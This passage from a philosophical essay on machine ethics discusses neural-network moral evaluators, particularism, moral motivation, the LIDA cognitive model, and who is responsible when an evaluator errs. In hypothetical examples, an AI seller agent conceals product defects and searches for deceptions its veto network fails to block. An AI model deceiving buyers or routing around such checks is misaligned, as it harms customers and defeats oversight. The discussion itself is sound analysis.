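Networks can take motives as inputs, as Guarini's did with revenge and self-defence. Suppose an engineer adds an input m that is 1 if a harm is a means and 0 if it isn't. A program then has to work out m from the plan, which is harder than it looks. The robot that builds the dam intends the book to block the flow. It only believes that the bleach will ruin the book, much as a patient can intend to have a filling and only believe that it will hurt. A program that reads the intentions literally would set m to 0 for both plans. Philosophers who write about the doctrine of double effect call this the problem of closeness.

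The program could instead simulate the plan without the sixth book. The mop would still save the other five books but the dam would not, so m is 0 for the mop and 1 for the dam. But this test gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose a neighbour misses a phone call because she is holding a door for the robot. The plan would have failed without her, so m is 1, even though the missed call did nothing to help the plan. The program could remove only the harm and leave the person or thing in place. This gives the right answer for the neighbour but brings back the first problem, because a waterproof book would make an equally good dam.

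The weight of m is another difficulty. People seem to count a means more heavily when it involves personal contact, so the training data would need pairs of cases with equal outcomes but different plans, both with and without contact. Feltz and May also consider the possibility that contact only helps people notice that a harm is a means. If so, an evaluator that takes m from the plan should give it full weight every time, with or without contact. Its judgments would then differ from most people's because people sometimes fail to notice that a harm is a means.

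All of this assumes that the recorded intentions are the ones that control the agent. In the meme market they weren't.

### Judging without principles

Anyone who chooses factors and weights for an evaluator seems to assume that moral judgement follows principles. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies that it needs them. His main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a factor which counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that he stole it from the library. If factors generally behave like this, any principle that says a factor always counts for an action, or always counts against it, is false. In Dancy's view, a good judge sees what matters in the case at hand and how it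 fits together. Dancy has suggested that neural networks might help to explain how someone could learn to do this from cases.

One good generalist reply, from Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, is that holism doesn't rule out principles, because a principle can include its own exceptions ("unless the lender stole it"). In the score for laughing at the cyclist's accident, for example, pleasure can switch between counting for and against an action, yet the whole rule fits on one line. Particularists answer that for real moral factors the list of exceptions never ends.

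People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that this would be a mystery if right actions had no pattern in common, and that any such pattern is a principle, however long. A trained network illustrates the argument, since its few hundred weights fix a verdict for every possible input. But a person could not state, teach or consult a "principle" of that sort. It seems to me that generalists gain little from the argument unless the pattern is also short enough to use.

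Guarini agrees with Dancy that a network can classify a fair range of cases without consulting a principle, but he thinks principles best explain how people revise a verdict after comparing two cases. In later work he also doubts that his networks support Dancy's form of particularism. He gives weight to what he calls surveyable standards, which are limited in length and complexity, such as "killing counts against an action." These standards don't settle a case alone, but people need them to say how cases are alike when they argue from one case to the next.

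The networks are weak evidence for either side because they were trained on Guarini's own labels. A network that reproduces the verdicts of someone who judges by principle may seem to use principles too, but that is little evidence of how people in general make moral decisions.

### Does the verdict move the agent?

Internalists about moral motivation think that a sincere moral judgement motivates by itself, at least a little and at least in rational people. On their view, a man who says that deceiving customers is wrong but feels no reluctance to do it doesn't really believe what he says. Externalists think he may believe it. David Brink gives the example of the amoralist, who recognizes what morality requires but doesn't care.

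Michael Smith bases his argument for internalism on the fact that good people's motivation follows their moral judgement. If such a person is persuaded that she ought to vote for the other party, she will come to want to. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by attributing to her a standing desire to do whatever is right. He calls that desire a fetish, because good people care directly about their friends or about fairness, not just about doing the right thing as such. Externalists reply that a desire to do right is not a fetish when affection fades or when someone is unsure what fairness requires.

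A BDI agent whose neural network can veto actions fits the externalist view that moral judgement does not motivate by itself. If a programmer deletes the line of code that connects the network to the reasoning cycle, the network still returns "impermissible", but the seller hides the defect anyway. An internalist would deny that the output was ever a moral judgement. With the line in place, the agent has the reliable link between judgement and motivation that Smith requires, because retraining the network changes what the agent does. But that link depends on something very like the desire Smith objects to, a desire to avoid whatever the network rejects.

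A veto does not change the seller's desires. It keeps looking for a profitable deception that the network does not block, whereas a shopkeeper who cared about her customers would not look for one.

An engineer could bring the agent closer to caring by adding the concern to its desires, for instance "buyers know what they are getting". The agent would then generate options for selling the kettle honestly. An errand robot with the desire that the flower beds survive would have a reason to plan to ring the neighbour's bell or replant what it had trampled, which a filter does not give it. However, somebody would have to write the desires down, and a learned evaluator was supposed to save that work. The BDI model does not settle whether such a robot would care about the flowers or only act as if it did, because that depends on whether caring requires feeling something.

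### Two models that start from psychology

BDI agents come from a philosopher's account of planning, and the factors used by the early evaluators mostly come from utilitarianism. Other researchers have started from theories of how human minds work. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen describe how LIDA, a general model of human cognition, could make moral decisions without any mechanisms specific to morality.

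LIDA runs in overlapping cycles of about 300 milliseconds and completes five to ten a second. In each cycle it builds a model of the current situation. Parts of this model compete for attention, and LIDA broadcasts the winner to all its other components, following a theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. The broadcast activates stored templates for actions, and LIDA selects one. Feelings are the only motivators. Each is a node in memory with a positive or negative value, and it makes some actions more likely and others less likely.

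Most moral decisions, on this account, take a single cycle. Harder ones need deliberation, and Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who would like to copy expensive software from work onto a home computer:

1. A small program called a proposer brings the idea to attention, and a timer starts.
2. The idea of copying is associated with stealing, which retrieves the rule against theft from memory.
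3. An objector brings up "that would be stealing", and the timer stops.
4. A supporter answers that most of the use would be for the company, and the timer starts again.
5. When the timer runs out without a further objection, the proposal goes forward, and LIDA will almost certainly act on it.

To prevent endless debate, each restart gives the timer a little less time. This is realistic, but it lets a proposal win while an objection to it is still unanswered. Suppose the timer starts at ten cycles and loses two with each restart, and the objection needs seven cycles to come back. The objection stops the timer when it is set to ten cycles and again when it is set to eight. At six, the objection comes back too late, and the employee copies the software. A strongly activated rule would come back sooner, and Wallach and colleagues expect such rules to outlast weak proposals.

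LIDA explains motivation better than the veto does. If the agent applies the rule often enough, it forms a new node, roughly "don't copy software without a licence", which becomes linked to negative feelings. The node then suppresses the proposal to copy before it comes up, so the objection becomes reluctance, much as it does in a child. Wallach and colleagues are unsure whether a number that stands for a feeling can do all that the feeling does. LIDA's account of intention is weaker. It treats the action selected in a cycle as the agent's current intention, which is far from Bratman's account, in which a traveller settles on a flight and plans the rest of the weekend around it.

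The second model, which Cervantes and colleagues published in 2016, draws on neuroscience as well as psychology. It assesses each option using the agent's preferences, good and bad experiences, ethical rules and current emotional state, then merges the results into one signal that guides the choice. The model covers more of what goes into a human decision than a BDI agent with a utilitarian evaluator does. But because it merges these factors, the ethical rules may be traded off against the others. In the first case study, a driver must decide whether to stop for a pedestrian. If the merging resembles a weighted sum, a strong preference for arriving on time and good past experiences of not stopping could outweigh the rule to give way.

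People do drive past pedestrians when they are late, so a model that does the same may describe human behaviour more accurately, but it would be a dangerous design for a car. A faithful model of human moral decisions should reproduce haste, bad moods and prejudice, which an engineer would want to keep out. Wallach and colleagues mention that negative feelings can become attached to outsiders in LIDA too. They call LIDA morally neutral, and say that nobody can tell how good its moral judgement would be without building and testing it, since it is only partly implemented.

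### The case against building them

One argument for building artificial moral agents is that people would learn about human morality from the attempt. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) rejects this argument because ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, which it says depends on emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of the situation. This objection applies to evaluators that compute pleasure, but less to LIDA, whose design includes emotion.

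Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue mainly against the claim that machines need ethics because they can harm people. Lawn mowers and lift doors can also hurt people, and we have always dealt with this by adding guards or sensors or limiting where people use them. They also deny that a machine needs ethics because it works where lives are at stake. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises the operator, who still decides. If a program is too complex to predict, they would restrict its surroundings, as the board restricts a program that plays Go. They see a contradiction in offering moral machines both as the answer to unpredictability and as a reason for public trust. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically.

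The dispute is partly about what the term "artificial moral agent" means. In a reply, Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019) apply it to machines designed to avoid unethical consequences, which would seem to include many of the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reserve the term for machines that at least represent ethics explicitly, and they allow that a network trained on ethical data could qualify.

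Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but they think safety is not enough for some other machines. Safety keeps a robot from pushing someone into a river but doesn't make it rescue someone who is drowning. A robot nurse without enough medicine for every patient has to decide whose safety comes first. A robot designed only for safety would press a patient to take his tablets after he has refused them, which ignores his right to choose. They see less need for a moral machine where a person can make the decision in time, so they would decide case by case which machines should be moral.

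By this standard, the seller seems a poor candidate, because a shop that prints every item's full specifications on the label has little need of a network to detect concealment. The robot with the mop is a better candidate, because no guard or sensor determines which book to lose and the robot must deal with the bleach before the owner comes home. But needing moral judgement doesn't show that the robot has it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that there is an agreed standard for calling a machine's judgement better. Formosa and Ryan reply that people often disagree about hard cases and still have to decide them, which is true, though people can also be held accountable for their decisions.

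### When the evaluator is wrong

Suppose the seller's network approves a presentation that conceals that a kettle has no switch-off, and the kettle sets fire to a kitchen. Formosa and Ryan distinguish several worries about such cases. People may blame the robot when they should blame its makers. Perhaps nobody is fully responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Punishing a robot may also make no sense.

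A hybrid agent's log narrows the search for a fault because it separates the verdict from what the agent did with it. An investigator could use the log and the training data to trace one of several possible faults.

| What the investigator finds | Who made the mistake |
|---|---|
| The evaluator had no input for safety features | Whoever chose the factors |
| It had the input, but the labels called such sales permissible | Whoever labelled the cases or approved the labels |
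| It rejected the sale, and the seller went ahead | Whoever programmed the veto |
| Factors and labels were sound, and the network misjudged a new combination | Nobody in particular |

Only the last finding leaves a gap. Formosa and Ryan think regulation or convention can fill it, for instance by making manufacturers or owners legally liable. They cite a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for a compulsory tax or insurance for users of self-driving cars. That would compensate the victims but would not satisfy people who want somebody punished, a problem John Danaher calls the retribution gap. Formosa and Ryan also borrow a comparison with dog owners, who can be responsible for what a dog does without controlling its every move.

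The comparison fits learned evaluators fairly well. Somebody chose to let the seller work unsupervised with a network that makes mistakes at a known rate, even though nobody chose the particular mistake about the kettle. If the shopkeeper did not know how quickly the risk grows with the number of presentations the seller can try, the question passes to the vendor, who had the test results and could have worked it out.
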